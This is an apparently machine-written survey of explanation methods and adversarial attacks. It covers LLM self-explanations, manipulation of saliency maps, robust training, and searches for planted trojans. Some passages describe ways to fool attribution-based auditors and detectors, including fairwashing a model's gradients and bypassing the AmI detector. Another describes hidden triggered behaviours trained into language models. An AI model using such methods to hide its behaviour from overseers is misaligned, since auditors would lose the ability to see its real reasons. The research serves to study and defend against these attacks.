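A larger comparison supports the view that size helps. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the model's prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, this share averaged 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. Most of that gain was already present in the 8-billion-parameter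 model, which reached 80% to 97%, depending on the prompt.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words behind its prediction and then edit only those. These edits were usually closer to the original text and fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence. But they didn't change the model's prediction more reliably, so the prompt made the explanations look better without making them more faithful.

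Changing the prediction is easy if the edit can be large. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, and would switch to low risk at 130. Saying that the patient would be rated low-risk at 110 is true but gives a poor idea of where the boundary is, and the same claim about 133 is false. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit preserved, but they couldn't compare it with the smallest edit that would have worked, because there are too many possible texts to check.

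Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using inputs with only two to four features. Their income task, for example, has 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so there are 1,920 possible inputs. They asked each of seven models for a prediction on every input, which gave them each model's entire decision boundary and the true minimal edit for every input.

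When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, 97% of the edits on the income task were valid on average, but across all tasks the models found the exact minimal edit only 2.9% of the time. OpenAI's o3 always made valid edits, but on house prices they overshot the minimal edit by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance. When asked to change a house so that its own price prediction would rise above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

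When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, the models tended to change the input too little. Validity on the income task fell to 36% because most edits did not reach the decision boundary. The models found the exact minimal edit 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Mayne and colleagues also tried different distance measures and twenty rewordings of the prompts on a Llama model, but these made little difference.

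They also looked for the cause of the failed edits. An unstable boundary was not the cause, since 91% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Arithmetic was not the cause either, at least for o3, which always picked the nearest of four candidates when asked. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, the model never tried to predict its own answer and discussed the boundary as if it belonged to some other system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

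The models in these three studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Researchers have also tried training models for the task. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) creates training examples by erasing each word of an input in turn to find the one that most affects the prediction, then building an explanation around that word. The model thus learns to imitate a saliency method, including its failure to detect words that matter only in combination.

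In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict whether a given edit would change its behaviour, which is easier than finding such an edit. They collected cases by having one model investigate another's odd responses. Gemma, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because its parameters were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts.

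Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the measured outcomes of such edits. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript and the proposed edit. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text had mixed results, and some explanations misled capable readers with specific but wrong counterfactuals.

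Better predictions don't show that a model has learned to inspect its own decision boundary. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

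## Saliency maps under attack and after robust training

An attacker can also change a model's explanation without changing its decision. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker who moves the highlighted region can misdirect the biopsy, and because the diagnosis stays the same, the doctor has little reason to suspect anything.

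### Changing the map and keeping the decision

The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues adapts projected gradient descent to change the saliency map instead of the prediction. The attacker chooses a measure D of how much the map has changed, such as the distance its centre of mass has moved or the share of saliency in a chosen region. Each round changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises D, within the usual limit of ε. After 300 rounds, the attacker keeps the picture with the largest D among those that still get the original prediction.

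The map is itself a gradient, so finding this direction requires the gradient of a gradient. To first order, a small change δ to the input changes the map by

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the table of second derivatives of the score. The running example, f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 + 0·x3, has no second derivatives, so its map is (4, 3, 0) everywhere and no attack can move it. Common image networks consist of many linear pieces. Within a piece H is zero, and the map changes only by jumping where two pieces meet. To get a usable H, the attacker replaces each ReLU, max(z, 0), with the smooth function softplus,

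log(1 + exp(βz)) / β,

which is close to a ReLU when β is large. The attacker then tries the finished picture on the original network.

A small change in the input can reverse a saliency map without changing the score. For the score f(x) = max(x1, x2), the gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01), although each feature differs by only 0.01 and the score is 1.01 at both points. Integrated gradients from zero also reverse, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), because the feature that is larger at the input is also larger all along the line from the baseline.

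Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet photographs on a small image network. Random noise of size 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000. That figure overstates the change, because the noise reordered the most salient pixels without substantially changing the overall shape of the map. Their attacks were far more effective than random noise at changing the maps, and integrated gradients were harder to attack than the plain gradient.

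They argue that saliency maps become more fragile as the number of features grows, and their attacks did do less damage on smaller images. Their worked example, a score of the form g(w·x), is weaker support. A sign attack on this score changes every gradient entry by the same proportion, which grows with the number of features. But such a change leaves the relative importance of the features the same, and their experiments measure relative importance. To change relative importance, an attacker needs a network with at least two units that respond to different features, as in the max example.

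Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the map, t is the target map, g is the list of the network's outputs and γ sets the balance between the two aims. In one case, the altered photograph's map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". For each of six explanation methods, they took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and gave one picture the map of the other, for example a dog with the map of a cat. The network, VGG-16, kept its classification in every case, and its outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals.

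Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that the sensitivity itself has changed, so the explanation methods are not broken. The max example supports them, since x1 is the only feature that matters at (1.01, 1) and x2 is the only one that matters at (1, 1.01). By the same reasoning, a gradient map that displays a sentence is the true gradient at that picture. The mistake is to read a gradient as the reason for a decision when it may describe the network only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input.

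### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these attacks geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. For a network with softplus units, they prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

(largest curvature) × (distance along the surface) ≤ β·C × (distance along the surface),

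where C depends on the network's weights. A ReLU network has sharp corners, where the curvature is unlimited. The bound also uses distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two pictures. Two nearly identical pictures can therefore have very different maps.

Their remedy is to compute the explanation on a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with softplus, using a β of about 1. The original network still makes the decisions. In the max example, we can smooth the ReLU after writing max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). With a β of 1, the map is (0.5025, 0.4975) at the first point and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the second, so the attack barely changes it. The smoothed map describes the model's behaviour over a wider region, but it is wrong about the point itself. At (1.01, 1), it gives the two features almost equal importance, although a tiny change to x2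 has no effect on the score.

In tests, smoothing restored the original maps. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful than attacks on the ordinary ones. SmoothGrad protected maps about equally well, but it needed 10 to 50 passes through the network to process its noisy copies of the input, while softplus needs only one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are the same for a one-layer network and a suitable kind of noise.

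Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, give a guarantee for SmoothGrad on networks of any depth. If the score's absolute value never exceeds F and the noise has standard deviation σ, the map changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance, so doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter. They also state that limiting the steepness of the score keeps the plain saliency map stable. As printed, this can't be right for networks with kinks, since the slope of max(x1, x2) never exceeds 1 and its map still jumps. The limit has to be on how fast the slope changes, and their training method imposes this by penalising the largest eigenvalue of H. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) averages attributions evenly over a region around the input and seeks a guarantee against every change of limited Euclidean length,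 which testing against particular attacks can't provide.

### Training for stable attributions

Smoothing changes the explanation and leaves the network as it is. One can instead train the network so that its attributions are stable. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, do this by minimising

loss(x) + λ · max size(IG(x, x′)),

where the maximum runs over all inputs x′ near x. IG(x, x′) stands for the integrated gradients of the loss along the line from x to x′, and "size" turns this list into a single number.

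Suppose that λ is 1 and the size is the sum of the attributions. By completeness, this sum equals loss(x′) − loss(x). The two loss(x) terms cancel, leaving the largest loss near x. Minimising this is ordinary robust training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. With a sum of absolute values and a one-point approximation to the integral, the same formula gives a penalty on the input gradient. Robust training and the gradient penalty therefore both restrain attributions, although their inventors wanted to protect predictions.

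The plain sum constrains the map only loosely, because changes can cancel. If an attack adds 5 to one feature's attribution and takes 5 from another's, the sum is zero even though the map has changed. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the absolute values. The table shows their results on photographs of flowers. The last column gives the share of the 1,000 most important pixels that stayed in the top 1,000 under the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues.

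| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Robust training | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Penalty on absolute attributions | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| Robust training plus penalty | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% |

Robust training alone accounts for 48 of the 58 percentage points gained, though it never computes an attribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser left the penalty term large, so better optimisation might increase the penalty's share of the gain. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, later improved on such results by about 3% to 9%, partly by penalising attribution changes more heavily at pixels that were originally important.

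For a linear score, the penalty on absolute values adds nothing to robust training. In the running example, the worst attack on a "yes" lowers x1 and raises x2. Both changes raise the loss, so the attributions of the loss have the same sign and can't cancel. Chen and colleagues prove this equivalence for one-layer models, and so does *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

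### How robust training concentrates attributions

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that robust training of one-layer models shrinks the weights of weak features. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and suppose that the loss falls as y·(w·x) rises. The sign attack lowers y·(w·x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A training step on the attacked input then changes the weight wᵢ in proportion to

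y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ).

The average of y·xᵢ measures how strongly the feature goes with the label. The other term pulls the weight towards zero. If ε is 0.1, a positive weight on a feature of strength 0.5 grows by roughly 0.4 per unit of step size, while a positive weight on a feature of strength 0.05 shrinks by roughly 0.05. These rates are rough because the size of a step also depends on how well the model already does on each example. The theorem accounts for this, but it assumes that the group of features in question is independent of the others given the label. It also describes a single average step, not the finished model.

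In a one-layer model, a feature's integrated gradient is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution. Robust training therefore concentrates attributions on strong features.

To see whether this also happens in practice, Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index, which is 0 when all features get equal attributions and close to 1 when a single feature gets nearly everything. They compared robust training to training with an L1 penalty, a standard way of pushing weights towards zero. The table shows how much each method raised the index above ordinary training, with attributions computed by integrated gradients.

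| Data and model | Robust training | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages, one layer | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Mushrooms, one layer | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Handwritten digits, deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Small colour photos, deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 |

The two methods do about equally well on the one-layer models. This fits the theory, since an L1 penalty also pulls every weight towards zero at a constant rate. On deep networks the L1 penalty has much less effect, so something other than small weights must concentrate the attributions there. The proof doesn't cover this other cause.

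### Adversarial examples that fool people too

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, an idea that dates from 1992. The penalty made training take slightly more than twice as long per batch. They then attacked the networks and asked 11 people which digits the altered pictures showed.

People chose the attacker's target as the most plausible answer for 16.4% of the handwritten digits altered by the Jacobian-based saliency map attack to fool a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. For photographs of house numbers altered by repeated sign steps, the rates were 46.3% and 40.0%. People also found more of the penalised networks' mistakes reasonable, with rates of 41.8% versus 26.0% on handwritten digits and 81.5% versus 63.3% on house numbers. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, and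 the p-values for the rates of unreasonable mistakes were 0.07 and 0.08.

A penalised network resists small changes, so an attack may have to make larger edits, which are easier to see. But making an edit larger isn't enough to make a 0 look convincingly like a 6. Participants said the ordinary networks were easily fooled by added noise, and one felt that the changes made against the penalised network were "more intentional".

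The penalised networks' gradients also looked smoother and easier to interpret, whereas those of adversarially trained networks were only slightly clearer than usual. Ross and Doshi-Velez took this as a sign that adversarial training works differently and doesn't make gradients as clear. Others soon found that it does, and the results may differ because Ross and Doshi-Velez used only single-step attacks in adversarial training.

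### Why robust gradients resemble objects

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks against projected gradient descent and displayed the gradients of the loss without smoothing. The robust networks' gradients followed the edges of objects, while ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The researchers also attacked the robust networks with much larger changes than in training, up to a Euclidean length of 40 instead of 1 for photographs. The resulting images often looked like pictures of another class.

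Their explanation is that robust training teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, so the changes it still responds to are more like the ones we respond to. Their evidence is pictures, and they call these experiments "only exploratory". *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about human-like robust networks still rested mostly on visualisations, and that the idea needed a rigorous definition. Learning to ignore faint changes also doesn't by itself explain why the gradient shows a dog and not the grass behind it, since people ignore faint changes to both equally.

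Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replace "looks like the object" with a formula. They define the alignment between an input and its gradient as

α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

For a linear score without a constant term, alignment equals the Euclidean distance to the boundary. In the running example at (1, 1, 1), x·∇f is 1 and the gradient's length is 5, so both alignment and distance are 0.2. With the score x1 + x2 + x3 instead, both would be 1.73, the largest value possible for this input, and the gradient (1, 1, 1) would equal the input. In this simple case, the more robust a model is at an input, the more its gradient resembles that input.

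Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks trained with gradient penalties of different strengths. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the decision boundary also had a higher median alignment, but within a single network, pictures further from the boundary were not visibly better aligned. On handwritten digits, distance and alignment were closely related within a network, but across networks the median alignment levelled off as robustness increased. Etmann and colleagues attribute these departures to nonlinearity.

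The ImageNet result is weaker evidence of resemblance than it seems. Before the absolute value was taken, x·∇f was typically about zero, so the gradient resembled the photographic negative about as often as the picture. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, pointing out that alignment also depends on how the image is encoded and that black pixels contribute nothing to x·∇f. Sarkar and colleagues note that when a training method makes maps resemble their images, the attribution can move away from an object that is darker than its surroundings.

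Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, who proposed Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, argue that robust networks have smoother decision boundaries, so the gradient at an input is closer to perpendicular to the nearby boundary and gives better information about it. This explains why the gradient becomes more informative about the decision, but not why the direction perpendicular to a boundary should look like a recognizable object, such as a dog.

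Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give an explanation based on the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. They split the gradient g into a part along the manifold and a perpendicular part, g_off. When small random noise has the same variance in every direction, the average squared change in the score is proportional to ‖g‖², and the off-manifold part of the noise accounts for a fraction ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖² of it. A model's gradient therefore lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the model mostly ignores off-manifold noise.

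Suppose again that, in the running example, debt (x2) equals income (x1) for every real applicant and x3 is always 1. The gradient (4, −3, 0) then splits into (0.5, 0.5, 0) along the manifold and (3.5, −3.5, 0) off it. The off-manifold part makes up 98% of the gradient's squared length (24.5 of 25). The score 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 agrees with the original score for every real applicant, but its gradient lies entirely along the manifold. The point (1, 1, 1) is 1.41 from this score's boundary, compared with 0.2 from the original score's boundary.

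Robust training favours the second score. It penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the model must stay sensitive along the manifold to classify the training data, so it becomes less sensitive in directions where this doesn't reduce accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier highlight only the parts of the input that distinguish the classes, such as the animal and not the background. They conjecture that people recognise this in a clear map.

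Srinivas and colleagues tested their account by measuring how closely a network's gradients resembled those of a generative model. The resemblance correlated with off-manifold robustness in networks trained with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial attacks. It was greatest at intermediate robustness. This is better evidence than a selection of pictures, but it uses similarity to a generative model as a proxy for human judgement. As they acknowledge, the division into relevant and irrelevant parts can also be trivial, because with a large set of varied classes even the background may carry information about the class.

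The accounts make different predictions. Etmann and colleagues' formula treats all pixels alike, so it gives no reason to expect the background to fade, while Srinivas and colleagues expect it to fade when it is irrelevant to the label. The formula for linear models also implies that more robustness always brings more alignment, but Srinivas and colleagues find that too much robustness makes gradients worse. If Tsipras and colleagues are right, the maps should depend on how well the attacks used in training match what people ignore. Clear gradients appear under several kinds of training, including some without attacks, which favours an explanation that depends less on the attack. However, this evidence is inconclusive because all these kinds of training make the network ignore small changes to pixels.

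Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training networks directly to have gradients aligned with human perception made them significantly more robust on several datasets.

### A clear map of a different model

A clearer map isn't necessarily a more faithful one. The scores 4·x1 − 3·x2 and 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 give the same result for every real applicant in the example, but more debt counts against the applicant in the first and in their favour in the second. Each gradient is faithful to its own model. If the bank uses the first model, the second model's cleaner map is therefore a wrong explanation of the bank's decisions.

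A dishonest bank could exploit this freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that someone can leave a model's outputs on the data manifold unchanged while freely choosing its derivatives perpendicular to the manifold. In the example, adding −0.5·(x1 − x2) to the second score changes nothing for real applicants, for whom x1 − x2 is zero. The gradient becomes (0, 1, 0), so income seems to play no part. The manipulation that Srinivas and Fleuret described adds the same function to every class's score and leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, but this one changes the loss gradient too, because it alters the model's predictions for unrealistic applicants.

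The bank could avoid the mismatch by also using the robust model for its decisions, but this can reduce accuracy. On the flower photographs, robust training lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Tsipras and colleagues built a dataset on which any classifier with at least 99% accuracy falls to 19% or less under attack, because accuracy above 95% requires using features that an attacker can reverse.

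Researchers can test whether a saliency map reflects the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the maps. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training pictures. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass and produces sharp outlines, gave maps that hardly changed when the later layers became random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

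Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their study of smoothing because it may not be sensitive to the model. Chen and colleagues write that a model with brittle attributions "can never be trusted", but they concede that a robust attribution isn't necessarily correct. An edge detector would probably do well on clarity and stability. In the max example, by contrast, the brittle map was correct at both points.

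Randomisation tests can detect a method that ignores the model, but passing them is only a minimum requirement. The gradient of the manipulated score, (0, 1, 0), depends entirely on the model's weights and still hides the role of income. The tests also don't help choose between an ordinary network and a robust one, because the ordinary network's noisy map and the robust network's clear map may both be accurate.

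### Using attributions to detect attacks

If an attack on a decision also disturbs the explanation, a defender might use explanations to detect the attack. In 2019, Yang, Chen and colleagues proposed a detector called ML-LOO, which removes each feature in turn, records the effect on the output, and flags inputs for which these effects have an unusual spread.

An attacker who knows about such a detector can include the map in the attack's objective. Dombrowski and colleagues' objective changes the map while keeping the outputs the same. An attacker can do the reverse, changing the decision while keeping the map the same. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used attacks of this kind to produce pictures that a network misclassified even though their maps looked normal.

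One well-known detector, AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability"), failed even without such an adapted attack. Tao, Ma and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for face recognition. They reasoned that a network recognises a genuine face by features such as the eyes and nose, while an attack works through parts of the computation that mean nothing to people. AmI looks for the neurons that respond to facial features, then makes a second version of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the others. If the two versions disagree about a face, AmI rejects it as an attack. Tao and colleagues reported that it detected 94% of attacks and wrongly rejected about 10% of genuine faces.

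Carlini replied in 2019 with the paper *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose abstract is just "No". Attacks that ignored the detector and only tried to make the network return any wrong identity reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%. AmI detects an attack when its two networks disagree, but both have the same learned weights, so an edit that moves a face well past one network's decision boundary can easily move it past the other's.

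## What attacks have revealed about learned features

A successful attack on one picture shows only that the model fails on that picture, unless researchers can use the attack to predict what the model will do with inputs they haven't tried. Several groups have made such predictions, but not all of them counted how often the predictions came true.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial edits work because they change patterns that really do predict the class. They use "feature" in a wider sense than a single pixel or table entry, to mean any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of

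y·f(x)

is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most harmful change δ that the size limit allows. A useful, non-robust feature helps with ordinary pictures, but an attacker can turn it against the model.

A non-robust feature can predict the class better than a robust one. Suppose one feature averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Another averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the values follow bell curves, the sign of the first feature gives the right class 84% of the time and the sign of the second 98%. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.2 lowers these rates to 79% and 2%. A network trained only for accuracy would still tend to rely on the second feature.

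The main experiment tests whether attacks really change such features:

1. Take a training picture and choose a target class.
2. Make a small adversarial edit so that an ordinary network returns the target class.
3. Label the edited picture with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog may have the label "cat". If the edits exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing of use from them. On a test with ten equally common classes, it would be right about 10% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues predicted that it would do much better, and it did:

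| Training set | Accuracy on small colour photos (ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Edited pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Edited pictures, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The accuracy in the last row is lower but in one way more impressive, because the network had an easier clue available than the faint patterns in the edits. Here the target depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, might have the label "cat". A network could fit the training labels by learning to call visible dogs "cat", but it would then get the dogs in the test set wrong. This one still classified 43.7% of the small photos correctly, so it must have picked up the faint patterns too.

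Goh replied that the edits might also have slightly strengthened robust features of the target class, which would explain some of the accuracy. Goh measured this leakage for the random targets and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the fixed targets, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks, and found that a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. Some adversarial edits therefore contain no pattern that helps classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples. So an edit that changes a network's decision isn't by itself evidence of a pattern in the data.

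Whether the edit also fools other networks is a better guide. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, an edit that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues therefore predicted that the architectures that learned most from the edited pictures would also be the easiest to fool with edits made to fool the original network, a ResNet-50. This held across the five architectures they tried, though five is few for a correlation.

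"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that removed non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, the researchers took an unrelated picture and changed its pixels until a robustly trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the training picture. They gave the result the training picture's label, then trained an ordinary network on these new pictures. That network was accurate on the original test pictures and fairly robust, although nobody had attacked it during training. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. A network's fragility therefore depends partly on its training data, and ordinary training doesn't always produce a fragile network.

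For bell-curve data like the two features above, they also worked out what robust training does. Ordinary training gives each feature a weight equal to its class average divided by its variance, which is 1 for the first feature and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the second. For small enough limits on the Euclidean length of the attack, robust training replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

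where λ falls as the limit grows. If λ is 10, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. The gradient no longer depends almost entirely on the fragile feature, and it points more nearly from one class average to the other. This is a further reason to expect clearer gradients in robust networks.

### Predicting mistakes with pasted objects

The relabelling experiment shows that the edits contain predictive patterns, but people can't see what the patterns are. To learn something a person can state in words, researchers have looked for recognisable objects that change a network's decision.

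Carter and colleagues found one with the method in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and recorded one layer's activity at a random position in each. They arranged the records on a map so that similar ones were close together, then divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the records and generated a picture that would produce the average activity. They labelled each cell with the class it most supports, which they estimated by multiplying the activity by the gradient of the class's score.

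Such an atlas can show what a class depends on. In one middle layer, windows, cranes and water support "fireboat". Windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, but water helps to distinguish the two. The atlas also helps to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change a network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Nobody would guess this from knowing about whales, so the atlas must capture something about the network. But one success can't show how often predictions from the atlas hold. The atlas also covers only activity from the sampled photographs, so it may miss what the network does with other inputs.

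Carter and colleagues used an interpretation to design an attack, and *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) does the reverse. Its attack changes the internal activity of an image generator, instead of changing pixels directly, to produce a patch. It inserts the patch at random positions in many photographs and adjusts it until a ResNet-50 tends to return the target class wherever the patch appears. A penalty on fine-grained variation keeps the patch from becoming noise.

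The patches still work when printed. Casper and colleagues printed the best ten of 100 patches and photographed each next to nine objects that the network normally recognises. The network gave the target class an average probability of 0.31 in these photographs. The average was 0.0024 when they instead pasted shrunken photographs of the target class into other pictures.

Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network treats a bee together with coloured balls as a fly. The researchers tested the idea by pasting in a traffic light, a natural object with coloured circles. In one photograph, the network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the change and "fly" 97% after it. A real traffic light doesn't contain the hidden fine patterns that a generated patch might, so the circles are a plausible cause.

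This is a proper prediction about new inputs, but the paper gives no overall success rate. For each pair of classes, Casper and colleagues tried an object on 50 photographs and showed the six in which it raised the target class's probability most. For most pairs they allowed up to ten objects, so the six pictures may be the best of as many as 500 combinations of object and photograph. They call the experiment a proof of concept. A stricter test would choose the object in advance, report the results for all 50 photographs, and compare them with results for objects of the same size that the attack had not suggested.

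### Searching for planted trojans

An interpretation is hard to score when nobody knows what the network has learned. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. They used 12 trojans of three types, all with triggers that people can recognise, and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover them. The right answers were fixed before anyone used a tool, so nobody could choose a favourable interpretation afterwards.

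They argue that interpretability tools have found few previously unknown bugs partly because many of the tools only analyse how a network behaves on a given dataset. Suppose a dishonest programmer changes the running example, f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 + 0·x3, so that it always returns "yes" when x3 is above 5. At (1, 1, 1) the saliency map is still (4, 3, 0). The map is correct, but the auditor won't learn about the rule unless the dataset contains someone with x3 above 5.

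Casper and colleagues ran a preliminary test of 16 attribution and saliency tools, which showed how difficult the benchmark is. They then tested seven methods that, like the patch attack, construct new inputs. These methods have the advantage of not needing an example of the trigger, but they need some sign of where to search. In the changed example, the gradient for x3 is zero until x3 reaches 5, so a search that follows the gradient from (1, 1, 1) would miss the rule too. A trojan in a deep network is easier to find if its trigger has a gradual effect. Success on planted trojans also may not carry over to flaws that a network learns by accident, which may not depend on one clear trigger.

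Researchers now run similar tests on language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in a model before and after further training gave it a hidden behaviour, such as a response to a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviour, but it requires the earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

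### Overlapping features

A newer hypothesis is that adversarial examples may arise from how networks store features. A layer with n units can keep at most n features completely separate, each with its own direction in the space of the layer's activity. It can store more if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This does little harm when only a few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that attackers might exploit the overlap.

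Suppose a feature's direction has a small overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. If an ordinary picture activates two of those others at a strength of 1, they add 0.2 to the first feature's reading, and the network can learn to ignore a disturbance of that size. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the first feature were fully present. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small changes to pixels add up, and the same argument applies here to internal features.

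*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features the network packs in. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how rare the features were, and predicted that networks with more superposition would be easier to attack. For one kind of attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability to a standard gradient attack also rose overall, but dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

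They then reversed the experiment by training the small networks to be robust. This reduced superposition, as they had expected, but it also made the networks more robust than one would predict from their remaining superposition. The arrangement of the features must therefore matter as well as their number.

In ResNet-18, a full-sized image network, Gorton and Lewis could vary only robustness and could not measure superposition directly. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But robust training could also simplify a layer's activity for other reasons, which would also make it easier to reconstruct.

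Gorton and Lewis also predicted that attacked pictures would activate more features than ordinary ones. In 100,000 pictures, the average number of active features in the last stage rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. They attribute the difference to projected gradient descent being the stronger attack. Another possible reason for the rise is that an autoencoder trained on ordinary activity may need more features to describe anything unfamiliar.

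### Predicting the direction of an attack

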